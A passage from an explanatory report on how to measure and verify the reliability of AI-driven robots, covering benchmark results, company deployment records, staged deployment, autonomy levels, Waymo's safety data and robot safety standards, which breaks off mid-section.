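- *Interventions per hour* is how often a person has to step in.
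- *Mean time between failures* is the average working time from one failure to the next. Some publishers count failures and assists together.
- *Share of work done without remote help* is the fraction of jobs that the robot finishes with nobody steering it from a distance.
- *Cost per unit* is the cost of the robot and the people who look after it, divided by the number of finished jobs.

### Converting between the measures

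Suppose a robot starts a new attempt every c seconds, succeeds with probability p, and needs one intervention for each failure. Then:

units per hour = 3600 × p / c

interventions per hour = 3600 × (1 − p) / c

mean time between failures = c / (1 − p)

The table applies these formulas to a robot that makes one attempt a minute. The last column assumes that each failure takes five minutes of a person's time.

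| Success rate | Units per hour | Interventions per hour | Mean time between failures | Robots per person, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54 | 6 | 10 minutes | 2 |
| 99% | 59.4 | 0.6 | 100 minutes | 20 |
| 99.9% | 59.9 | 0.06 | about 17 hours | 200 |

Raising the success rate from 99% to 99.9% adds only about one finished job every two hours, but it cuts the need for help by 90%. In practice, the number of robots one person can support would be lower, because some failures happen at the same time.

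Whether that reduction saves money depends on what the person does between failures. If the robot costs $10 an hour and the person $30, and the employer pays only for the minutes spent helping, each job costs about 46 cents at 90% success, 19 cents at 99% and 17 cents at 99.9%. But if a site has only one robot and someone has to stand by all day, each job costs about 67 cents at both 99% and 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% saves money only when that person can leave or look after more robots.

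Mean time between failures also makes slow robots look more reliable than they are. If a robot works twice as fast with the same success rate, it fails twice as often per hour, although it still finishes the same number of jobs between failures.

### PhAIL: four policies on a warehouse job

PhAIL, the Physical AI Leaderboard, is a benchmark from the company Positronic Robotics that applies these measures to order picking. A single arm moves wooden spoons, towels, scissors or batteries from one tote to another, with a limit of 30 seconds per item. Software picks one of four policies at random for each run. The operator doesn't know which one is running and can intervene only by triggering a safety stop. *Introducing PhAIL* gives the first results, from which the last column follows:

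| Who or what controls the work | Units per hour | Items moved | Minutes between failures or assists | Units between failures or assists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, by hand | 1,331 | 100% | – | – |
| Person, teleoperating the arm | 330 | 100% | – | – |
| π0.5 | 64 | 48.5% | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 60 | 47.7% | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| ACT | 44 | 35.0% | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| SmolVLA | 18 | 10.8% | 2.7 | 0.8 |

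π0.5, GR00T and SmolVLA are VLAs, while ACT is a smaller network that learned only from PhAIL's own demonstrations. The best policy works at 5% of the speed of a person using their hands. The two human rows help to explain the gap. People are four times slower when they work through the robot, and π0.5 is another five times slower than they are. A policy that only matched the teleoperators would therefore still work at a quarter of the speed of bare hands.

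Between failures, π0.5 runs about one and a half times as long as SmolVLA and handles about five times as many items.

The four-minute figure for π0.5 includes failures that didn't require a rescue, because PhAIL counts an item as a failure if the robot has not placed it when time runs out. A longer limit would therefore raise the figure. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) reports that operators stopped π0.5 for safety in only about 7 of 165 runs, and SmolVLA in nearly one run in five. They stopped robots for trying to put one tote inside the other or push totes off the table, among other things.

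Arkhangelskiy also plots the share of items each policy has placed by any given time. The height at which the curve levels off shows reliability, and how steeply it rises shows speed. The best policy depends on how the curves are summarized. GR00T places the most items within 30 seconds. ACT has the best chance of beating a teleoperator on a single item, because some of its successes are very quick. π0.5 comes first when each policy's average time per item, with a heavy penalty for failures, is compared with a teleoperator's, though the data can't distinguish it from GR00T. By that measure, the best policies are about seven times slower than the teleoperators.

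Small changes to the workstation mattered as much as the choice of policy. GR00T's completion rate fell by 22 percentage points when the outside camera stood on the opposite side from the tote the robot was picking from, because the other tote blocked the camera's view. Every object had appeared in training, and the policies did best with spoons, for which they had the most training data, though spoons may also be easier to pick up than scissors. Positronic used each policy's standard training recipe without tuning it, so a company preparing a policy for a customer could probably do better.

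### Epoch AI's fourteen tasks

PhAIL measures one job closely, while Rivière and Denain's February 2026 survey for Epoch AI covers 14 jobs using whatever evidence existed. They defined each task in enough detail to make clear when a robot fell short. In the furniture task, for example, the robot must assemble a model it has never trained on, taking no more than four times as long as an average person. They then looked for the best robot of any shape, reviewed its reliability, speed, cost and ability to cope with new objects and places, and gave the task one of five grades.

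| Grade | What it requires | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value | Picking and placing varied items; underwater inspection |
| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or role | Delivering food; transporting a person inside a building |
| Validated in lab | Most of the task, with reasonable reliability, in controlled settings | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
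| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Early research | Fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Only four of the 14 tasks had reached regular use or a pilot, and three of those mainly involve moving around, which requires less precision than handling objects. An error of 10 centimetres is acceptable when a robot crosses a room but would make it fail to grasp a glass. For the seven tasks in the bottom two grades, most of the evidence came from demonstrations, often of a small part of the job. A few narrower skills were already in real use. The battery maker CATL had humanoids inserting connectors into battery packs, with a claimed reliability of 99%, and professional chefs used a robot called Zippy to cook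 meat. In the best furniture demonstration, a robot positioned planks while a person did all the screwing. No robot had attempted the full PC task.

The middle grade covers very different amounts of evidence. For package sorting, the main evidence was an uncut one-hour video of Figure's humanoid working with a claimed 95% accuracy at about a quarter of a worker's speed. Laundry also had a commercial record. At Monster Laundry, DYNA Robotics' system folded more than 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. Rivière and Denain still kept laundry in the middle grade because the towels were uniform, unlike the clothes in a household basket.

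Even the top grade is based partly on inference. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse picking robots succeed more than 99% of the time, possibly 99.9%. For underwater vehicles, the two inferred high reliability from years of commercial use. This inference is reasonable because customers tend to drop machines that keep failing, but a robot can also stay in service with a lot of human help.

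The tests of autumn 2026 added evidence mainly about unfamiliar settings. In September, Figure reported that its humanoids completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as completed only if the robot finished the whole task (Salvador 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). In February, Rivière and Denain had seen no sign that Figure's tidying worked in new places. The September result fills part of that gap in the evidence, but a robot that fails in 44% of trials is still far less reliable than a working machine needs to be.

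GPT-6 Astra handled many unfamiliar tasks without robot demonstrations, but its failures with plugs and puzzle pieces give little reason to raise the grades for precise insertion. It is also too slow for most production lines. Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports that in Nvidia's tests, decisions took 18.56 seconds on average, and that putting one pen in a holder took more than four hours and cost $55. A loading job at BMW allows 37 seconds, enough for about two decisions.

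### The best company records

Companies now publish more about robots at work than they did a few years ago, but usually as totals. The table shows some of the largest records.

| Robot and job | Total output | Time | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, loading metal parts at BMW | 90,000+ parts | 1,250+ hours | Targets only |
| Agility's Digit, moving totes at GXO | 100,000+ totes | Since 2024 | About 98% accuracy "while on-task" |
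| Digit, all nine customer sites | – | 65,000+ hours | – |
| DYNA's system, folding towels | 200,000+ towels | Three months | 99% passed quality check |
| Boston Dynamics' Stretch, unloading boxes | 50 million boxes | – | Over 99%, by roboticists' estimates |

**Figure at BMW.** Figure's humanoid robot moved sheet-metal parts from racks or bins to a welding fixture at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month deployment with ten-hour weekday shifts. Assembly Magazine (2025) adds that two robots did the work. The deployment's 1,250 hours equal 125 such shifts, or about six months of weekdays if only one robot worked at a time.

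Figure set three targets. Each cycle had to take no more than 84 seconds, including 37 for loading. The robot had to place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles per shift, and it had to complete each shift without any interventions. Figure did not publish its results for any of these targets.

The totals give a rough estimate of the robot's speed. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts required 30,000 cycles. Over 1,250 hours, that averages one cycle every 150 seconds, nearly twice the target time. The robot may have been slow, or the hours may include testing and waiting for the line.

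The targets also differ greatly in difficulty. A ten-hour shift has about 430 cycles, so a robot could make loading errors in four of them and still meet the accuracy target. To get through 95% of its shifts without intervention, it would have to complete about 99.99% of cycles without help.

Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, BMW's own account, confirms the 30,000 cars and calls the deployment successful, but it has no intervention figures either. BMW has since given Figure's next robot, Figure 03, a harder job at the same plant. The robot picks unsorted parts out of large containers and arranges them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. A customer's decision to continue is useful evidence, although a company may also continue a pilot because it expects later versions to do better.

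**Digit.** Agility Robotics had to disclose its finances when it went public in November 2026, so outsiders know more about its business than about most rivals'. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, reports more than 65,000 operating hours across nine customer sites. The record that a customer has most clearly confirmed comes from the logistics company GXO, whose warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, has used Digit since 2024.

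Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) points out that neither Agility nor GXO has said how many hours the 100,000 totes took. The published figures are consistent with either a slow or a fast pace. Agility lists three robots at GXO. If each had worked one eight-hour shift every weekday for two years, it would have averaged about eight totes an hour. At one tote a minute, the total would take only about 1,700 robot-hours, less than 3% of Agility's reported hours.

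Digit's price is better known than its output. Agility plans to charge about $8,500 a month for its next model, Digit v5. Sankar (2026), in *Agility Robotics*, calculates that this comes to $49 an hour for a robot that works one shift, about twice the cost of a warehouse worker. The two costs are equal at 300 to 350 hours a month, or roughly two shifts, if the robot does as much per hour as a person. At half that pace, it would have to work about 650 of the roughly 730 hours in a month. GXO's chief executive has said that the company has not yet made a return on its humanoids but expects one in a couple of years.

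**Warehouse arms.** Machines built for a single job have much larger records. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, an arm on a mobile base, has unloaded 50 million boxes and now handles about 800,000 a week across all sites, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). At that volume, a 99% success rate would mean 8,000 failures a week, and a 99.9% rate would mean 800. Stretch works alone only while unloading, so an employee must bring it to each container.

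Rivière and Denain report that Amazon's Vulcan, which works in an area closed to people, runs at close to human speed and rarely calls for help, but they don't say how many interventions it needed. In December 2026, HumanoidMegaHub reported that a new Amazon model with 62 billion parameters was already running on 500 robots. That number shows how widely Amazon uses the model but not how well it works.

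Some evidence suggests that VLAs can improve working robots. Fortune (2026) reports that the company Nomagic says adding one to its picking robots at a Swiss online retailer roughly halved the interventions they needed. Nomagic used the VLA for the situations where its robots most often got stuck. Without the original rate, though, a reader can't tell how often the robots still need help.

### What the totals can hide

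A company chooses which site, task and period to report. According to Nexithon Technologies, the G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks without an error in an eight-hour trial. If the trial was a typical shift, then by the rule of three this is good evidence of a failure rate below about 0.13%, or at least 2.7 hours between failures on average. But a robot with a 99.9% success rate would complete that many tasks without an error in about one shift out of ten. If the company ran ten trials and published only the best, the result would be much weaker evidence of reliability.

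Digit's 98% accuracy "while on-task" may also leave out time spent charging, waiting or under repair. A robot that works for two hours of a shift can have the same accuracy as one that works for eight.

Remote help is harder to detect. Suppose a robot attempts 60 jobs an hour and finishes 54 alone, and a remote operator helps it finish five of the other six. The company can truthfully report 59 finished jobs and a completion rate of 98%. If each intervention takes four minutes, the operator spends 20 minutes of every hour on that robot and could handle at most three like it. Loki Robotics acknowledged that its cleaning robots often needed teleoperation, but a company could publish the same totals without disclosing the help.

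Sales figures do not measure how many robots are at work. More than 16,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Counterpoint Research estimate that HumanoidMegaHub cites, but most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and public venues. The founder of the robotics company LinkerBot estimates that about 20,000 were installed in 2025 and that only a few thousand are working. Even the count at a single customer can be uncertain. The manufacturer Schaeffler said in July 2026 that three of Agility's Digit robots worked in its US plants, while Agility's slides listed eight.

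Orders are better evidence when the buyer is independent. Sankar found that $1.1 million of Agility's $1.8 million in 2025 sales came from related parties, such as its investors. Agility's largest order, for 1,000 robots, also comes from a related party, which earns rights to buy Agility shares as the robots go into service.

A trustworthy record would need to disclose:

- the exact job, including what people do before and after the robot's part, and any changes to the site
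- the number of robots, the dates, and the hours they were scheduled to work as well as the hours they worked
- every attempt and every correctly finished unit, over the whole period
- every intervention, whether on site or remote, with its cause and the minutes it took
- safety stops, damage and injuries
- results from all comparable sites, including those where the customer ended the trial
- the full cost, including engineers and remote staff

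The customer or an outside auditor should do the counting, or at least check a random sample of shifts against video. The CODEW's *Autonomous & Robotics Watch* (2026) reports that the Chinese company AGIBOT proposed its own measure of productive robot work in October. A common measure would make companies easier to compare only if they also published the hours and interventions behind it. GXO's warehouse software probably already logs each tote, so matching those logs with the Digit robots' working hours and calls for help may supply much of the missing information.

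## Staged deployment and the tests between stages

A good record at one warehouse doesn't show that a robot is ready for a second warehouse, or for a shift with no staff nearby. Companies usually approach such changes through staged deployment. They release the robot into wider or less supervised use step by step, and it has to pass a test before each step. The usual path has five stages:

| Stage | What may vary | Who catches failures | Test before moving on |
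|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Objects, positions and lighting that researchers choose | A researcher near the emergency stop | Success rate over many trials, some with unfamiliar objects |
| Pilot with staff beside the robot | One customer's real goods during real shifts | Staff on the spot | Interventions and safety stops over weeks of shifts |
| Supervised work with remote help | Whatever normally happens at a few sites | A remote operator | How often the robot fails without calling for help |
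| Unattended work in a limited setting | Anything within stated limits, such as one floor of one building | The robot, which has to notice the problem and reach a safe state | Damage and injuries over a long period |
| Wider settings | New buildings, tasks and users | The robot | The earlier tests again, for each new place and task |

Once staff leave the robot's side, its ability to notice its own failures becomes much more important. Suppose it fails at 10 jobs in 1,000. If it calls for help with nine of them and the operator fixes all nine, the customer sees a failure rate of 0.1%. If it calls for help with only five, the customer sees 0.5%, even though the robot fails just as often. Some failures also happen too fast for remote help, such as a glass pushed off a kitchen counter, which hits the floor in under half a second.

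### Levels borrowed from driving

Robotics has borrowed the idea of numbered levels from cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard usually called J3016, defines six levels of driving automation. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey from November, proposes six similar levels for robots.

| Level | Cars (SAE J3016) | Robots (the 2026 survey) |
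|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person does all the driving | A person controls every movement |
| 1 | The car helps with steering or speed | The robot performs single skills, one command at a time |
| 2 | The car handles steering and speed while a person watches constantly | The robot does one predefined task while a person watches constantly |
| 3 | The car does all the driving in some conditions, but a person must take over when asked | The robot does multi-step tasks, and a person must help on request within a set time |
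| 4 | The car does all the driving in some conditions, and nobody has to take over | The robot completes long jobs in a limited domain, and people deal with exceptions remotely |
| 5 | The car can drive anywhere a person could | The robot can work anywhere, for users with no training |

The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 matters most for staffing, because a Level 4 system has to stay safe even if nobody responds to its request for help. The survey places today's general robot policies at Level 3, since they have trouble diagnosing and correcting their own errors. It found no explicitly validated example of sustained, unattended Level 4 operation across a broad domain.

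A single scale works fairly well for cars because the task is always driving. Each level of the robot version raises both the range of tasks and the robot's independence, but a robot can advance on one without the other. DYNA Robotics' napkin-folding robot did one predefined task, which is Level 2, but ran for 24 hours without intervention, which is closer to Level 4.

Other scales rank robots by different criteria. *Robotics Levels of Autonomy* (Knuhtsen, Patel and colleagues, 2025) ranks them by the skills that are becoming commercially viable, from scripted motion at Level 0, through picking and placing, moving around and low-skill handling, to delicate tasks that depend on force at Level 4. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) ranks them by the range of what they can do, from performing a single task at Level 1 to meeting all everyday human needs at Level 5. Depending on the scale, a "Level 3"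 robot could therefore be one that calls a person when it gets stuck, one that folds laundry in a pilot, or an early general-purpose machine.

### One robot at several stages

Even on a single scale, one level rarely describes a whole robot. A home robot might vacuum unattended, fold towels with occasional remote help and load the dishwasher only under teleoperation. Similarly, *From Screens to Scenes* (2025), a survey of robots and other embodied AI in healthcare, notes that a system can be further along its five levels in perception, for example, than in learning or in dealing with people.

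The driving levels avoid part of this problem. As Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains, they describe features rather than vehicles. Each feature has an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which it should work. One feature might cover freeway traffic jams, and another a particular neighbourhood in good weather.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) uses levels, T0 to T5, to rate how well the evidence supports a claim about a robot. Each claim covers one system and body doing specified tasks in a specified environment, with specified people in charge. The evidence does not automatically hold after a significant change to that set-up, so a new gripper or a software update could move a robot back a stage.

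A deployment stage applies to a specific combination of robot, task and site. A company with one robot model, five tasks and ten sites has 50 combinations to assess. It probably can't afford to test each one from scratch, but it can test the sites that differ most and check whether the earlier results hold there.

### Waymo's path to driverless service

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, is the best-documented case of staged deployment. From 2009 to 2015, Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously, with trained drivers ready to take over. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, lists 11 crashes involving the cars, of which two caused injuries and none caused a death. The 1.3 million miles were too few to show whether the cars injured people less often than human drivers do.

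Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. That October, it published a study of more than 6 million miles on public roads, in which its cars had only minor collisions. Waymo (2021) then simulated how its software would have handled most of the fatal crashes that occurred in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017.

Records from cars with nobody at the wheel came later. Waymo completed its first million such miles in January 2023, with two collisions serious enough for a police report, according to Waymo (2023). By December, after more than 7 million miles, Waymo reported 85% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. A later study covered 56 million miles, enough to compare serious injuries, which were also 85% less common. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the service grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April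 2025.

The latest figures on Waymo's safety page cover 271.3 million driverless miles in five areas up to June 2026. The counts in this table were calculated from the published rates and differences. The categories overlap.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | −82% |
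| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | −95% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |

Waymo makes this comparison itself, but it uses crash reports that US regulators require and publishes their identification numbers so that others can check the results. Human drivers leave many crashes unreported. Waymo adjusts the human injury rate for this but not the rates for airbags or serious injuries, so it may understate its advantage on those two. An empty robotaxi has no passengers to injure, which lowers Waymo's injury rate but can't explain the low number of injured pedestrians. The human figures leave out freeways, so the comparison doesn't cover freeway driving.

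Each new city starts with much less evidence. In September 2025, Waymo (2025) gave no comparison for Atlanta because its cars had driven too few miles there. Waymo (2026) first included the city in June 2026. By the end of that month, its cars had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta and had about 7 injury crashes, compared with about 56 expected for human drivers over the same distance. They had no crashes with serious injuries, compared with about two expected for human drivers. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having no such crashes over that distance. The Atlanta data alone are therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but weak evidence that they have fewer crashes with serious injuries.

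### How many miles show that a car is safe?

Traffic deaths are rarer still, at 1.09 per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. By the rule of three, with miles in place of trials, the distance is about 3/0.0000000109, or 275 million, miles.

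A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. A single death in that time would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles if the true rate equalled the rate for human drivers.

Waymo says its fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it probably passed 275 million miles in July 2026. This total does not show whether its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers, because the company's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, and the national death rate includes freeways and motorcycles. Waymo also drove almost all of these miles after opening the service to the public. Kalra and Paddock had argued that no company could drive enough miles to test this before release, so the decision to release has to rest on other evidence.

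Testing takes fewer miles when it counts events more common than deaths. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common, so about 3.9 million miles without one would support the same conclusion about injuries. Near misses, such as braking hard to avoid a cyclist, are even more common and would need fewer miles still. Using them assumes that near misses lead to crashes at about the same rate for a machine as for a person. But a cautious car might brake hard often and almost never crash. A car that fails to detect cyclists wouldn't brake for them, so hard-braking records would make it look safe.

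In simulation, developers can run a rare situation thousands of times with small changes. The results are only as good as the simulated sensors and the simulated behaviour of other road users. Replaying old fatal crashes, as Waymo did, tests whether the car would avoid them, but it may miss mistakes that only a machine would make.

**Gradual release.** A small fleet limits the harm while evidence accumulates. Suppose driverless cars were ten times as dangerous as human drivers. Over 3.9 million miles they would cause about 0.4 deaths on average, but about 30 injuries, compared with three for human drivers, so the company would have a clear warning. This argument assumes that the faults that kill people also cause many non-fatal injuries, that the company would stop when warned, and that the next city resembles the last.

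General-purpose robots have a harder version of this problem, because every task needs its own evidence. Housework also has no benchmark like the one police reports provide for driving. If regulators accepted one injury per million hours, a company would need about 3 million hours without an injury to show that its robot met the limit. A thousand home robots working four hours a day would take about two years to reach that total, and a major software update could make the early part of the record irrelevant.

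### Remote operators in the home

Homes are among the most varied settings a robot can enter, because people buy new pans, move the furniture and leave toys on the floor. Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would have a large consumer market even at about $20,000. Figure's humanoids completed 56% of trials in unfamiliar homes, still well below that reliability.

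The company 1X is already selling a home humanoid, NEO, for $20,000 or $499 a month, according to Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO in October 2025, every task required a remote operator, DroneXL (2025) reports. 1X says owners can schedule one of its experts to guide the robot through any chore it hasn't yet learned.

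A year after that test, NEO still depended on people. Some movements in a July 2026 video of its new hands were pre-programmed or remotely controlled, according to 钟 (2026), in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, which cites Wired. In late October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reported that NEO was on sale but was controlled by an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset. 1X planned to deliver it by December but had not specified which functions would be autonomous at launch, according to OODA Loop.

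NEO is therefore entering one of the widest settings while its autonomy is still at an early stage. The risk is lower because a remote operator chooses the robot's actions and can refuse dangerous ones. 1X could then hand chores over to the policy one at a time, as the policy passes a test for each. But the operator probably couldn't stop a 30-kilogram robot from falling on a child, and can see inside the home through the robot's cameras.

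The Robot Report argues that 1X should make remote operation the product, with workers elsewhere cleaning homes and hotels through its NEO robot. It says the company should disclose when a person is in control and build in strong privacy safeguards. This could be a useful service, but its growth would not be evidence of progress in autonomy unless 1X also published the share of chores that NEO finishes without an operator.

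### Safety standards for robots that balance

A car in trouble can usually brake or pull over, but a robot that balances will fall over if it shuts down. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that stopping immediately can also be dangerous when a robot is carrying a load or touching a person. The safe response depends on what the robot is doing, which makes it much harder to specify than an emergency stop on a fixed arm.

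Existing standards leave a gap for robots that actively balance while moving around industrial sites. BSI, Britain's standards body, explains that the main standard for industrial robots (ISO 10218) does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and that the standard for driverless industrial trucks (ISO 3691-4) excludes robots that actively balance. A third standard, ISO 13482, does not address industrial sites. A study group at IEEE (2025), an engineering association, found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still.

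ISO 25785-1 is the planned remedy for industrial sites. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta, a supplier that takes part in it, so the standard should appear around mid-2028. In late 2026 it is a committee draft, and the committee is still reviewing the text. The standard, titled *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers legged and other self-balancing robots only in industrial environments, so it would apply to a humanoid in a warehouse but not to NEO in a kitchen. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a separate project on requirements common to service and industrial robots, was only a working draft in January 2026.

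### Training data and commercial pressure

The best argument for deploying robots early is that they produce training data as they work. A thousand home robots under remote control for two hours a day would produce about 730,000 hours of recordings a year, compared with the roughly 500,000 hours used to train Generalist's GEN-1. The recordings would also come from a thousand different homes, and scaling studies suggest that variety of settings matters more than the number of demonstrations. 钟 describes 1X's strategy as getting into homes early, collecting data and raising the robot's intelligence step by step.

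This is a good reason to put supervised robots into homes early, but not to remove the supervision early. An operator's corrections are some of the most useful data a robot can collect, and the robot stops receiving them when the operator leaves.

Companies, however, are under commercial pressure to remove the operator. If operators cost $20 an hour, NEO's monthly fee of $499 would pay for about 25 hours, or less than an hour a day, with nothing left for the robot. Investors' expectations add to the pressure. Agility Robotics' stock-market listing valued it at $2.5 billion, but its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,362, according to Nexithon Technologies. Its largest order, worth $300 million, ships in 2027. A company in this position has strong reasons to read a borderline result favourably, though these figures don't show that Agility has rushed any test.

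Companies can reduce the temptation by fixing the test before they run it. For example, a company could agree with a customer that remote staff will stop watching a robot only after it completes 3,000 jobs in a row without an unreported failure. By the rule of three, this would show that such failures affect fewer than about 0.1% of jobs. The agreement also has to limit retries. A robot with unreported failures in 0.1% of jobs has a 5% chance of passing on a single attempt, but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten.

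The agreement should also specify when supervision resumes, such as after two unreported failures in a month. Reporting rules can help too, like those that require Waymo to report even minor crashes to US regulators. A similar requirement for home robots would let outsiders see problems in the first thousand homes before a robot company expands to the next ten thousand.

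## Will there be a single breakthrough moment?

Staged deployment assumes that robots become useful one task and one place at a time. Many founders and investors instead expect a "ChatGPT moment" in which general-purpose robots arrive all at once, and some think it came in autumn 2026. Whether they are right depends largely on which event they mean, because people use the phrase for several.

### What a "ChatGPT moment" could mean

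In January 2025, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said the breakthrough moment was "just around the corner", according to NVIDIA (2025). A year later, a press release from NVIDIA (2026) quoted him as saying that it "is here", but in his keynote the same day he said "nearly here", according to Fortune (2026). In the release, the company lists the claim among its forward-looking statements, the legal term for statements about the future that may turn out wrong.

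In Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026), Huang defines the moment as the point when machines begin to understand, reason and act in the real world. RT-2 arguably began to do this in 2023, so we can't use his definition to tell whether anything special happened in 2026.

ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch, and the Financial Times column *Don't hold your breath for robots' ChatGPT moment* argues that robots are a long way from anything similar. Shipment figures support this. Companies shipped about 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026. If annual shipments doubled every year from that level, it would take more than ten years to ship 100 million. One robot can serve several people and need not be a humanoid, but each one still has to be manufactured.

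Others use "ChatGPT moment" to mean a level of ability. Yicai's *人形机器人离ChatGPT时刻还有多远* (2026) reported in August that people in China's robot industry were trying to replace the vague phrase with definite standards and dates. For example, Gao Yang, chief scientist of Spirit AI, told Reuters in September that he expects a "GPT-3.0 milestone" by mid-2027, when a person will be able to ask a robot for something in ordinary language and it will make a reasonable attempt (AsiaOne, *Chinese 'robot brain' startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year*, 2026).

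Attempting a job is much less than finishing it. GPT-3 came out about two and a half years before ChatGPT, so if robots kept to the same timetable, Gao's milestone would put their ChatGPT moment around the end of 2029. In August, The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* placed them a generation further back. Comparisons with successive GPT models at least allow for degrees of progress.

For many people in the industry, the breakthrough moment was the release of GPT-6 Astra, because it changed their minds. Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, said in October that his biggest mistake had been not believing in AI enough, according to Huxiu. Xu Huazhe, a roboticist at Tsinghua University, said that earlier language-model upgrades hadn't enabled robots to do tasks they couldn't do before, but Astra had. Experts did not all reach the same conclusion, however. In an informal poll of more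 than 100 researchers at a robotics conference in Pittsburgh, about a third agreed that robot research was over, while the largest group saw the new models as tools.

Jia Peng, a co-founder of a Chinese robotics company, instead wants a "Claude Code moment", named after Anthropic's coding tool, when robots do productive work. He thinks it will take another three to five years.

| Meaning | Position in December 2026 |
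|---|---|
| Mass adoption within months | Far off |
| One robot handles most spoken requests | Not reached. Figure's robots completed 56% of trials in unfamiliar homes, on only three kinds of job |
| A result that changes experts' minds | Happened for many in September 2026 |
| Robots do productive work | True of some narrow jobs, such as warehouse picking |

These events need not happen close together. As Fortune points out, the models behind ChatGPT had existed for several years before its launch, and an easy-to-use product made the difference. A robot company might have a similar success with a policy that sets no records, and some record-setting policies might never lead to a product.

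### The case for gradual change

Rodney Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* argues that forecasters go wrong by confusing research, hype, deployment and economic change, which move at very different speeds. A research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Software typically takes another twenty years or more to spread, and hardware takes longer. Technologies that reshaped the world economy did so only after more than fifty years of large-scale use. Brooks first heard a talk about a self-driving car on a freeway in 1987 and rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. By August 2026, Waymo had permission to run about 4,000 cars in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the cars there.

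ChatGPT is an exception to the twenty-year rule. It spread quickly because its users already owned computers and phones, and Brooks notes that copies of software cost nothing extra when the machines already exist. Robots could have a similarly sudden moment if millions of capable ones were already in homes and workplaces, because a much better policy could reach them all in one update. No such fleet exists yet, so the slow work of building and deploying one has to come first.

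The Financial Times column adds practical reasons for slow adoption. Kroger, an American supermarket chain, announced in November 2025 that it would close three of its eight robotic warehouses. Such warehouses need so much expensive equipment that they are profitable only when demand is steady and high. Planning one can take three years, so an early error in the demand forecast is costly. Robots that fit into existing workplaces should reduce this risk, as the column acknowledges. Agility's plan to charge monthly for Digit reduces it further.

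The column also raises battery life as an objection. Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot runs for about 90 minutes, whereas warehouse staff commonly work ten-hour shifts. This objection is weaker, because a robot folding towels at a bench can stay plugged in, and Figure covered ten-hour shifts at BMW with two humanoids. The column's concern about safety has held up better, since the standard for industrial robots that balance themselves is still a draft and doesn't cover homes.

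Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* listed a dozen weaknesses of the humanoids that companies were promoting. He wrote that they had not demonstrated any practical work, which was too strong even then, given Digit's work at GXO and Figure's at BMW. He also wrote that every plan for robots in customers' homes relied on a remote operator, and this was still true of 1X's NEO in late October.

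Robots can seem to have mastered a skill long before they have, as with stairs and doors. In March, Quanta Magazine (2026) asked two leading humanoid developers whether their companies' robots could handle any staircase or doorway. Jonathan Hurst of Agility said "not reliably", and Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, didn't think the problem was totally solved. Robots had already won medals for door opening in Holson's challenge, but each had to get through only one door.

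### How a threshold creates a leap

Slow, steady progress can still look like a breakthrough if people count only finished jobs. As in the table-clearing example, if a job has n independent steps and the robot succeeds at each with probability p, then

chance of finishing the job = pⁿ

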